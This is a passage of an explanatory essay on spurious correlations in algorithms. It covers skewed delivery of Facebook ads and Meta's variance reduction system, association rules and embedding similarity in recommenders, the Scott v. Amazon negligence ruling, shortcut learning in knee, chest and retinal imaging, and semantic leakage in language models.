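| Black instead of white | Black users | +18.1 | +25.3 | +23.4 |
| Female instead of male | Women | −2.6 (not significant) | +7.8 | +13.8 |
| Child instead of adult | Women | +9.2 | +13.3 | +16.4 |

*Effect on the audience in percentage points, from a regression by Kaplan and colleagues. "Younger users" are those up to about 45.*

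Some of these skews match familiar assumptions. Ads showing Black faces went more to Black users, and ads showing older faces mostly went to older users. Pictures of children went more to women, which Kaplan and colleagues connect with the stereotype of women as caretakers. But in the test that included all ages, pictures of women did not go more to women. Women made up only 43% of the audience for pictures of teenage girls, and men aged 55 and over received a disproportionate share of the ads showing younger women. An employer who chose a young woman's photograph to attract young women could therefore have paid to reach older men.

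The researchers then placed generated adult faces on backgrounds for the same eleven jobs. A Black face raised the Black share of the audience by about 10 percentage points on average. For one lumber ad, the audience was 55% Black when the picture showed a Black man and 28% when it showed a white man. The share of women still varied with the kind of job, but the gender of the face had no detectable effect on it. If ads simply reached people who resembled the person pictured, the gender of the face should have mattered too.

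### Meta's variance reduction system

In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postal code. The restrictions did not address delivery, which is how Facebook chooses who in the targeted audience sees an ad. Ali and colleagues pointed out that the restrictions could even increase the effect of delivery, because broader audiences give Facebook more people to choose from.

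In a later settlement, reached with the US Department of Justice in 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to address delivery directly by introducing a variance reduction system for housing ads. It later extended the system voluntarily to job and credit ads. For each demographic group, the system compares the group's share of the times Facebook showed the ad with its share of all ads shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences across groups. If men and women each account for 50% of the eligible audience's ad views, but men account for 40% of this ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%.

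While the ad runs, the system raises or lowers its bids to bring the proportions closer together. A model chooses the direction using the latest measurement of variance and a list of numbers that summarises the viewer, but it does not receive the viewer's race or gender. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help, so Meta is using one set of learned associations to counteract another.

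In June 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first independent test of the system on real ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. In each pair, they labelled one ad as a housing ad, which switches the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender variance was mostly below 5% even without the system, so there was little to correct.

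The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This method partly assumes that the system works. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women would not have reached such similar audiences if their content had still been affecting who saw them.

Although Meta's system improved the balance of audiences, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, the audience became more balanced even though both groups being compared saw the ad less. The researchers also split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same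 total budget.

Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement for counting the times an ad appears, not the people who see it. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The system also had much less effect on job and credit ads, the categories Meta had added voluntarily. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit ad.

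Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried budget splitting in a live campaign on Google Search rather than Facebook. A state agency was advertising a website for small-business owners and wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks, the part of the campaign that sought clicks had gone 55.0% to men, among users whose gender Google had inferred. The researchers replaced that part for six weeks with separate campaigns for men and women. Google does not let advertisers target people of unknown gender separately, so some of the new campaigns included them with men or with women.

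The campaigns aimed at a single gender lowered men's share of the audience to 52.2%, but cost more. The campaigns that included people of unknown gender were cheaper, but men's share was 54.7% (99% confidence interval 53.3% to 56.1%), so these campaigns may have made no difference to who saw the ads. They did divide the spending more evenly, but equal spending reaches fewer women when women cost more to reach, as they did in the single-gender campaigns.

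### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

In Europe, the disputes have concerned job ads. The campaign group Global Witness placed ads for real vacancies on Facebook and let the delivery system choose the audience. In the United Kingdom, men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots, while women made up 95% of the audience for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. The group ran similar tests in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, according to KVIA. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the ads used gender-neutral pictures and wording. If so, the kind of job was enough to skew delivery without a man or a woman in the picture. Unlike the tests with transparent images,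 these tests do not separate the effect of automated classification from that of early viewers' responses.

Bureau Clara Wichmann and Global Witness took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, so a complainant need not prove intent. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the institute decided that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. The institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds.

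France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, similarly found on 10 October 2025 that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to describe what it would do. Meta rejected the ruling in early November. A spokesperson said the company was assessing its options, according to NDTV.

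### Whether skewed delivery reflects real interest

The main argument in defence of skewed delivery is that groups respond to different things. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Joachim Baumann and colleagues showing that if two groups click on an ad at different rates, showing it to both equally will produce fewer clicks, even if the platform predicts every person's behaviour perfectly. The advertiser would get less for its money, and users would see more ads that do not interest them. The album ads are a plausible example, if Black and white listeners differ in their taste for country music and hip-hop. In the Google campaign that sought clicks, men clicked more often than women, which may be why the campaign favoured them.

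Differences in interest do not explain all of these results. People could not see the photographs in the transparent images, so the photographs could not have made the ads more interesting to anyone. Lambrecht and Tucker's ads went mostly to men, although women clicked more. Where men's and women's interest does differ, the auction can enlarge the difference, so a 96% male audience for a mechanics ad does not show that men are 24 times as likely as women to respond to it.

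Group averages are also a poor guide to what a particular woman wants. If a woman who wants to work as a mechanic never receives the ad, she cannot click on it, so the platform gets no response from her that might correct its estimate. A "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice would not help her either, because it appears only with ads that a user sees.

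## Why unrelated products and apps are recommended together

Online shops and app stores also choose what to show people, often by listing items "related" to the one on the screen. On 13 April 2011, the researcher Mike Ananny was installing Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, from Android's app store. The first related app listed was Sex Offender Search, advertised as a way for parents to find sex offenders living nearby. Ananny described the pairing in an Atlantic article that Xtra Magazine also published as *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*.

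He worried that people would treat the store as neutral and read the list as evidence. A man unsure of his sexuality might be frightened away from Grindr, and someone who already believed that gay men are a danger to children might feel more certain of it, although research has repeatedly rejected that belief.

Ananny considered four explanations. Many people who downloaded one app might also have downloaded the other, but he thought this unlikely because the apps had such different audiences. An employee might have linked them by hand. The store's software might have treated their categories, "Social" and "Lifestyle", as similar, although both categories contained many other apps. Or the software might have matched words in the two apps' descriptions. The only word he found in both was "sex", which also appeared in the description of an app about marine biology.

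Nobody outside Google has established which explanation, if any, was right. The Eticas Foundation notes that outsiders cannot check because Google does not publish its algorithms. In *App Discovery with Google Play, Part 2* (Balashankar, Koc and Guimaraes, 2016), Google employees described a system that recommended apps based on a user's earlier downloads, but this does not show how the store worked in 2011. Several common recommendation methods could produce such a pair, and each can fail in a different way.

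### Counting what people choose together

*Collaborative filtering* recommends items from patterns in what many users chose, without reference to what the items are. In its simplest form, a program counts how often items occur together and looks for association rules, such as "people who buy pepper tend to buy salt". Emily Riederer (2021), in *Why machine learning hates vegetables*, explains three standard measures of a rule that leads from item A to item B:

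- **support:** the share of all baskets that contain both A and B
- **confidence:** the share of baskets containing A that also contain B
- **lift:** the number of baskets containing both, divided by the number expected if A and B were independent

Suppose a shop has records of 10,000 baskets, each from a different customer. A is in 50 of them, B is in 40, and 4 contain both. The measures are then:

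- support: 4/10,000 = 0.04%
- confidence: 4/50 = 8%
- expected number with both: 50 × 40/10,000 = 0.2
- lift: 4/0.2 = 20

Customers bought the two items together 20 times as often as they would have if the purchases were independent (a lift of 20), but only four people bought both. If two people had, the lift would be 10. The probability that four or more people would buy this particular pair by chance is only about 1 in 23,000, but a shop with 1,000 similarly rare items has about 500,000 pairs, so around 20 of them would reach that level by chance.

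Ranking by lift also favours rare items. The largest possible lift for a pair is 1 divided by the share of baskets that contain the more common item. If one item is in half of all baskets, its lift with any other item cannot exceed 2. For the pair in the example, the limit is 200. Ranking by confidence instead favours common items. If half of all customers buy bananas, about half of those who buy any unrelated product will also buy bananas, which gives a confidence of about 50%.

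A high lift can also come from a confounder, such as how many apps people install. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 phone owners like trying new apps, and each of them has a 10% chance of installing app A and an independent 10% chance of installing app B. The other 9,000 install neither. About 100 people will have A, 100 will have B and 10 will have both. If the installs were independent across all 10,000 people, we would expect only one person to have both, so the lift is 10. Yet among the 1,000 who like trying new apps, having A doesn't change the chance of having B.

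Ananny's reason for doubting the first explanation is therefore weaker than it looks. If the store used a measure like lift, it could have linked the two apps even if few people had both, as long as that number was higher than the apps' popularity would predict. For example, if 2,000 of a million people had one app and 1,000 had the other, 20 people with both would produce a lift of 10, even though 99% of the first app's users did not have the second. Showing the pair could then strengthen the link, because some people would install the second app after seeing it listed.

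### An app that advised against vegetables

Riederer found a stranger recommendation in a fitness app she used to record her meals. The app repeatedly warned her of a "negative pattern" in which her total calories tended to be higher on days when she ate certain vegetables. She had been copying the same entries from day to day to save time, and used green beans and cauliflower to stand for any vegetable she ate, so the log showed the same vegetables in the same amounts every day.

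This ruled out the simplest explanation, a correlation between the amount of vegetables and calories, because a quantity that never changes cannot correlate with anything. Riederer acknowledges that she may have forgotten an entry on some day, which would have created slight variation. She suspected that the app sorted days into high-calorie and low-calorie groups, looked for association rules, and reported any with high confidence.

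She tested the idea on an invented log of 15 days, 10 of them high in calories. One food appeared every day and another only on the high-calorie days. For the first food, the rule "this food, therefore a high-calorie day" had a confidence of 10/15, or 67%, the same as the overall share of high-calorie days. Its lift was 1, meaning no association. For the second food, the confidence was 100% and the lift was 1.5. If an app reported every rule with a confidence above, say, 80%, it would warn users who exceeded its calorie threshold on more than 80% of days against any food they ate daily.

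Her diagnosis is a conjecture, since she did not know what method the app used and did not test it further. But her example shows that such a method could produce the warnings even if vegetables and calories were unrelated. The choice of measure also matters, because lift would have removed the rule.

### Items as lists of numbers

Counting pairs works poorly when most items have few buyers, because most pairs never occur. Many recommenders therefore learn an *embedding* for each item, a list of numbers that is similar for items people use in similar ways. One method, matrix factorisation, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, like the table of Facebook Likes that Kosinski and colleagues compressed. It then finds a short list of numbers, or vector, for each user and each item, so that the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector is close to their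 entry in the table. The dot product is calculated by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. For a user with the vector (2, 1) and an item with the vector (1, 1), it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

If the same people choose two items, the same user vectors must give both items high scores, which tends to make the item vectors point in similar directions. The method uses only people's choices, so a drill and a novel can have similar vectors if they share buyers. To find related items, developers often compare vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

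Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that these similarities can be arbitrary even when the model's predictions are not. They studied a linear model in which X is the table of users and items, and each item has one row in a matrix A and another in a matrix B. A user's vector is the sum of the A-rows for the items that user chose, and an item's own vector is its B-row. One common way to train the model is to choose A and B to minimise:

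‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

Here ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The first term measures the prediction error. The second discourages large numbers, and λ sets how strongly. Both terms depend on A and B only through the product ABᵀ.

Now take any diagonal matrix D with positive numbers on its diagonal. Replacing A with AD multiplies each coordinate of the user vectors by one of those numbers, and replacing B with BD⁻¹ divides the same coordinate of the item vectors by it. The product is unchanged:

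(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The new matrices therefore give the same predictions and minimise the formula equally well. But stretching some coordinates more than others changes the angles between the item vectors, and so changes their cosine similarities. An example with two coordinates shows how large the effect can be.

| Version | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted scores | Cosine similarity of the items |
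|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Items' first coordinate tripled | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Items' second coordinate tripled | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

*Three sets of vectors that make identical predictions.*

A shop using the second version would list the items as closely related, while one using the third would treat them as near opposites. The purchase data give no reason to prefer any one version. Steck and colleagues also show that when the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the similarity between any two different items exactly 0.

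The problem depends on how developers train the model. A second common method minimises:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

This penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, so rescaling changes the total penalty. In the example, the squared entries add up to 9 in the original version and about 21 and 24 in the other two. The solution is unique apart from rotations, which leave all angles unchanged. Steck and colleagues caution that a unique answer is not necessarily a good measure of similarity. They also cite evidence that the first method, which leaves the similarities undetermined, predicts held-out data better.

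To see the effect on data where the correct groupings were known, the study simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five groups. It then trained two models with 50 coordinates and plotted the similarities between items. Three reasonable rescalings of the first model gave very different pictures of which items belonged together, and the second model gave yet another.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the derivation but blames the training method instead of the measure. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change those lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the vectors' directions. His proof that the constraint rules out every rescaling overlooks some special cases. For example, if the two items in the table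 had vectors of length 1 with the same directions as in the original version, some rescalings would change the angle between them while keeping both lengths at 1. With many items pointing in varied directions, such exceptions disappear. Steck and colleagues likewise suggest training for cosine similarity from the start, or comparing items by the model's predictions instead of their embeddings.

### Items that share an embedding by accident

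Large platforms can also link unrelated items because of how they store embeddings. A recommender keeps its embeddings in a table, but there may be too many users, videos or ads to give each one its own row. A standard solution is a hash function, which converts each ID number into a row number in a fixed but effectively random way. When two IDs get the same row, called a collision, they share one embedding. Training on one item then also changes the model's representation of the other, even if the two have no content, buyers or viewers in common.

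In *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with the hash function that most models at Meta use by default. They assigned 150 million user IDs to tables of different sizes and compared the results with those of a new method.

| Rows in the table | Collisions with ordinary hashing | Collisions with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 48.2% | 33.3% |
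| 150 million | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| 200 million | 29.6% | 0% |
| 500 million | 13.6% | 0% |

*Collision rates for 150 million IDs, from Zhao and colleagues. The new method could check up to 256 rows for each ID.*

More than a third of the IDs collided even though there was a row available for each one, as expected from random assignment. If 150 million IDs are each assigned at random to one of 150 million rows, about 1/e of the rows, or 36.8%, stay empty, so the same number of IDs must land on rows that are already taken. Including the IDs that were assigned to those rows first, about 63% of IDs share a row with at least one other.

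Under ordinary hashing, a new video can start with the embedding of an unrelated old one, and training must undo this before the embedding can represent the new video properly. The new method records which ID occupies each row of the embedding table. If a new ID's row is taken, the program checks the following rows until it finds a free one. It can also clear the rows of items that have not appeared for a set time.

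In live tests at Meta, the effects on prediction were real but small. A video-ranking model that served about 3 billion people a month improved on 14 of 17 prediction tasks. The largest published gain was 0.38%, in predicting what people would share. In a second model, videos less than 48 hours old received 0.83% more views of any kind (impressions). Collisions may therefore be very common yet rarely produce a visibly strange recommendation. One likely reason is that the ID is only one of many features, and the others still distinguish the items.

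Some systems also give each item several rows. *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes a model that Airbnb tested in production, in which each of about 10 million listings uses six rows in a table of 16 million. The table also holds rows for hosts and locations. On average, nearly four listings use each row, so partial overlaps are common. But two listings would be indistinguishable by ID only if they shared all six rows, and the chance of that is negligible.

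Another approach allows collisions but tries to make them happen between similar items. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta does this for ads. A model first converts an ad's text, images or video into a list of numbers. A second model finds the closest match in a set of 2,048 reference lists, subtracts it, finds the closest match for the remainder in another set, and so on. The matches form a sequence of code numbers that runs from general to specific. The first number might stand for food, the first two for pizza, and the first three for pizza ads in English. The recommender looks up an embedding for each level and adds them together, so a new pizza ad starts with what the recommender learned from earlier ones.

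Zheng and colleagues found that half of the ads in Meta's system left within six days, so with random hashing, the same embedding row represents one ad after another. They also observed that an exact copy of an ad received a new ID, and therefore a different embedding and prediction. Adding semantic IDs to the production model reduced the average difference between copies by 43%. Some difference remained, perhaps because the semantic IDs supplemented the model's other features instead of replacing them.

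However, people may not find items with similar content equally appealing. In another live test, the researchers randomly replaced some recommended items with others that shared the first part of their code. People clicked less often, but the drop was smaller when the shared part was longer. Zhao and colleagues warn that semantic IDs can blur differences between items. Semantic IDs could also produce a pair like the one Ananny saw if the model that processes the content gave too much weight to a word such as "sex".

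### The negligence claims against Amazon

A recommendation can also be harmful when the association behind it is accurate. On 19 February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Scott v. Amazon.com* that Amazon must face negligence claims over the deaths of four people aged 17 to 27. They died by suicide in 2020 and 2021 after ingesting a chemical they had bought on Amazon. The case concerns the sale of the chemical, but the families also cite the products that Amazon recommended beside it.

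The families allege that Amazon's algorithm directed people who viewed the chemical to other products that could assist in a suicide, under headings such as "Frequently bought together". They say Amazon sent reminder emails advertising these products and deleted reviews in which bereaved relatives warned how people were using the chemical. They also allege that Amazon had known of such deaths since at least 2018 and kept selling the chemical without restrictions.

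The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. Amazon had asked for the claims to be dismissed before trial, and at that stage a court must presume the alleged facts are true. Justice Whitener (2026), in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, wrote for the court that suicide does not automatically break the legal chain of causation between a seller's negligence and a death. The court held that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid the foreseeable harm of selling the chemical, and that a jury should decide whether suicide was foreseeable. It listed the recommendations among the allegations but did not rule separately on whether recommending products together can be negligent.

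Justice Steven González wrote in a concurring opinion that he saw no difference between marketing the products together online and placing them together on a shelf. He added that a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or intentional if the families prove their allegations.

Amazon argued in court that the chemical's danger was obvious or known and that sellers should not be liable when people misuse a product that is not defective. It said there was no principled way to decide how much misuse would require a shop to stop selling a product, and that the families' theory could expose retailers to liability after a single report. The court replied that Amazon could still raise misuse defences later in the case.

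Halverson (2026) reported in *WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon 'suicide kits' can proceed* that, after the ruling, an Amazon spokesperson offered condolences to the families and said the company disagreed with the decision but remained committed to customer safety. Amazon maintains that the product was never intended for direct consumption and, like many products, can be misused. The company restricted sales of the concentrated chemical to business customers in 2022 and tightened its rules again in November 2025.

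The evidence does not yet show how Amazon's system chose the recommendations. The headings suggest that it relied on what customers viewed and bought together. If so, the system may have correctly detected a real pattern, since people with the same purpose would have looked for the same products. A program that only counts such choices cannot distinguish a dangerous combination from a harmless one, such as a tent and a sleeping bag, but the company that runs it may be able to. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Washington Supreme Court Allows "Suicide Kit" Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026) that it filed a brief disputing Amazon's claim that it could not know which customers were at risk. EPIC argued that Amazon's extensive customer data gives it insight into how customers are likely to use products.

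On 12 March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit revived a similar suit by two other families in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026). The court relied on the Washington ruling and expressed no view on whether the claims would ultimately succeed.

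## Knee X-rays that predict whether a patient drinks beer

Besides anatomy, a medical image contains traces of the machine that took it and of the clinic's way of labelling it. These traces can correlate with facts about the patients, as the metal token on the chest X-rays correlated with pneumonia. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, tested whether a network could predict facts about patients that the images should not reveal.

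Hill and colleagues used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). Five clinical sites took the X-rays, and participants answered questions about beer and refried beans when they enrolled. They trained one ResNet-18 network to predict who avoided beer and another to predict who avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

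Hill and colleagues called the exercise a "parlour trick" and chose the targets because they were absurd. If a network had predicted future knee pain equally well, readers might have taken the result as a discovery about knees. Nobody thinks a knee X-ray shows whether a patient dislikes refried beans, so the score had to come from something else. The researchers also ruled out luck.

Other networks identified the patient's sex from the images with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%, according to ZME Science, and could also predict the manufacturer of the X-ray machine. Hill said they could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had found in an earlier paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, that patients' demographics and outcomes varied significantly between sites, so recognising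 the site would help to predict both.

The network could also use the patient's sex. If the men in the study drank more beer than the women, a network that could distinguish male from female knees could predict beer drinking better than chance. It would be using real anatomy, but that anatomy would be related to beer drinking only through the patient's sex.

The study doesn't establish which of these clues the beer network used. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* quotes the study's caution that a model's ability to learn to spot a variable "merely establishes potential". Removing the clues one at a time didn't settle this either. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as only marginally successful, because the networks then learned other clues they had previously ignored. This would be expected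 from gradient descent, which does little to strengthen other clues while one clue keeps the error low.

### Two clinics with different machines

A network could get a good score without any information about individual patients. Suppose two clinics of equal size use different X-ray machines. At clinic A, 80% of patients drink beer, and at clinic B, 20% do. A model that detects only the machine predicts that everyone at A drinks beer and nobody at B does, and it is right for 80% of patients.

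Its AUC is also 0.80. To see why, pick a random drinker and a random non-drinker from the two clinics together:

- **Drinker from A, non-drinker from B:** 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, all ranked correctly
- **Drinker from B, non-drinker from A:** 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, all ranked wrongly
- **Both from the same clinic:** the other 32% of pairs, all tied

A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Within either clinic, every patient gets the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

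Calculating the AUC separately for each clinic tests whether the model can distinguish beer drinkers from non-drinkers there. Accuracy would not show this, because the model is still right 80% of the time at each clinic by giving the more common answer. Ordinary held-out testing would not show it either, because the new patients would come from the same two clinics. At a third clinic with A's machine but a patient mix like B's, the model would be right only 20% of the time.

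If two clinics of equal size have shares of drinkers p and 1 − p, a model that predicts drinking from the X-ray machine alone has an AUC of p. An AUC of 0.73 would therefore require clinics with 73% and 27% drinkers. Differences that large seem unlikely in the knee study, so site probably does not explain the whole result.

Testing a model within each site rules out only the differences between sites. Suppose that at a single clinic, with equal numbers of men and women, 70% of the men and 40% of the women drink beer. A model that detects only sex would still predict beer drinking with an AUC of about 0.65. To rule out sex, testers would also have to compare men with men and women with women, and the groups soon become small. Dividing 4,789 people by five sites, two sexes and four age bands gives 40 groups averaging about 120 people.

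### Chest drains and scanners

The same problem affects models that doctors might use. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists documented cases, including one in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly. In another, networks used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A drain treats the condition, so a network that detects drains does best on patients doctors have already diagnosed and may miss those who still need treatment. Measuring performance among patients without a drain tests for this problem.

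*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes similar findings about COVID-19, where networks could use confounders in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in photoacoustic tomography, which forms images from the sound that tissue gives off when it absorbs light.

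### Confident predictions from the edges of a picture

Some of the patterns that networks use are hard to name, unlike a drain or a scanner. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest part of a picture that would keep a network's confidence above a chosen level. Their program repeatedly blanked out the pixels that mattered least to the prediction, stopping when any further removal would have pushed confidence below that level.

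Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, reached 90% confidence from about 9% of an image's pixels on average. These pixels lay mostly along the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. For a picture of a pizza, they came mainly from the plate and the table, and for traffic lights they included patches of sky. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for high confidence based on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person.

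They then checked whether the patterns were real regularities in the data. They kept only 5% of the pixels in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and trained new networks on what remained. The new networks classified test images reduced in the same way with 92% to 95% accuracy, about as well as networks trained on whole pictures. Four people averaged 19% on the task, where guessing would give 10%. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 50% to 54%.

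This comparison may overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. An existing network selected which pixels to keep, and its selection depended on the category it predicted, so the pixels' positions could have helped the new networks identify the category. The border result shows that the edges were enough for a confident prediction, but not that the network did not use the object when it had the whole image.

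### Better on average, worse for most patients

A hospital choosing between models would probably pick the one with the best average score. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works when the model is used in a new setting. They trained 1,800 networks on images from four collections to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth.

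Overall, networks that did better on the original collections also did better on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But the researchers found 55,000 of the new images, 77% of the total, on which those networks tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60. Both results are possible if the gains on the remaining images outweigh these losses. For example, a network that is 2 percentage points less accurate than another on 77% of the images and 15 points more accurate on the other 23% is still about 2 points more accurate overall.

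The researchers found the 55,000 images by searching for a set with this property, which makes the result look more dramatic. To guard against a chance result, they used some networks for the search and others for the test. The correlation stayed positive in random sets of images and nearly disappeared in the images that networks most often got wrong, so difficult cases alone don't explain the reversal. Networks that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest cavity.

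Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. A negative correlation is a weaker finding because it describes a trend across many networks, not the rank of the best one. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the reversal to spurious correlations but did not identify the features responsible. The search is hard for a hospital to use because it needs correct labels for the new patients, and the model is supposed to supply those labels.

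### Sex differences in photographs of the retina

Eye research gives a reason not to dismiss every prediction that doctors cannot explain, even after the knee study. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin et al. trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known that sex could be predicted from the retina. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra et al., 2020) reports that colleagues wondered whether the network was detecting traces of mascara.

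Researchers can check such a signal by testing the model on images from a different hospital and camera. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network on images from UK Biobank, a large health study, and tested it on 252 photographs taken with a different camera model at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, for whom accuracy was 69.4%. For the others it was 85.4%, close to the original accuracy. A network that depended on the first camera should have done badly on both groups.

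Testing a model at a new hospital does not rule out a confounder that is present at both hospitals. If men at both had more severe eye disease, for example, a network could use the disease to predict sex. Researchers can deal with known confounders by matching the groups. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026) describes a study of 2,967 photographs from people with diabetic eye disease, in which the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that the network could still predict sex.

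A feature that people can measure without the network is more persuasive still. Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each photograph in turn and recorded how the prediction changed. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, mattered most often, and they found that the angles between blood vessels there differed by sex. They also tested and rejected the idea that the network detects a pattern left in the retina by the inactive X chromosome that women usually have in each cell. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, as female.

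*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* confirmed five differences between male and female retinas by measurement. For instance, male eyes had longer retinal vessels, more vessel branches and a darker area around the optic disc. The researchers then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, they did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart, and afterwards they improved significantly. In Dieck and colleagues' online quiz, which taught mainly the vessel angles, people averaged only 54%.

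No comparable evidence connects knees with beer drinking. To establish such a link, a researcher would have to show that it held within each site and among people of the same sex, age and race, then find something in the knee that differed between drinkers and abstainers.

Even for the retina, known features do not fully explain how networks predict sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that Yamashita and colleagues predicted the sex of young adults from measurements such as colour, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc, with an AUC of about 0.78. The groups and methods differ, so the gap between 0.78 and the networks' 0.97 is only a rough guide to how much remains unexplained. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still calls the specific features behind the networks' predictions elusive.

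## Language models that carry irrelevant details into their answers

A detail in a language model's prompt can affect parts of the generated text that it has no bearing on. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it added "school bus driver". American school buses are yellow, but liking yellow is very little evidence that a man drives one. The researchers used the term *semantic leakage* for the influence of an irrelevant detail in a prompt on the meaning of what a language model writes next.

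When a prompt said that a man liked koalas, GPT-4o gave eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food. When someone wanted to use a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. A word can also affect the answer through a meaning that the prompt does not use. In one prompt, a woman got "cold feet" before speaking and later hurt part of her body, and GPT-4o chose her ankle as the injured part.

### How an earlier word shifts later ones

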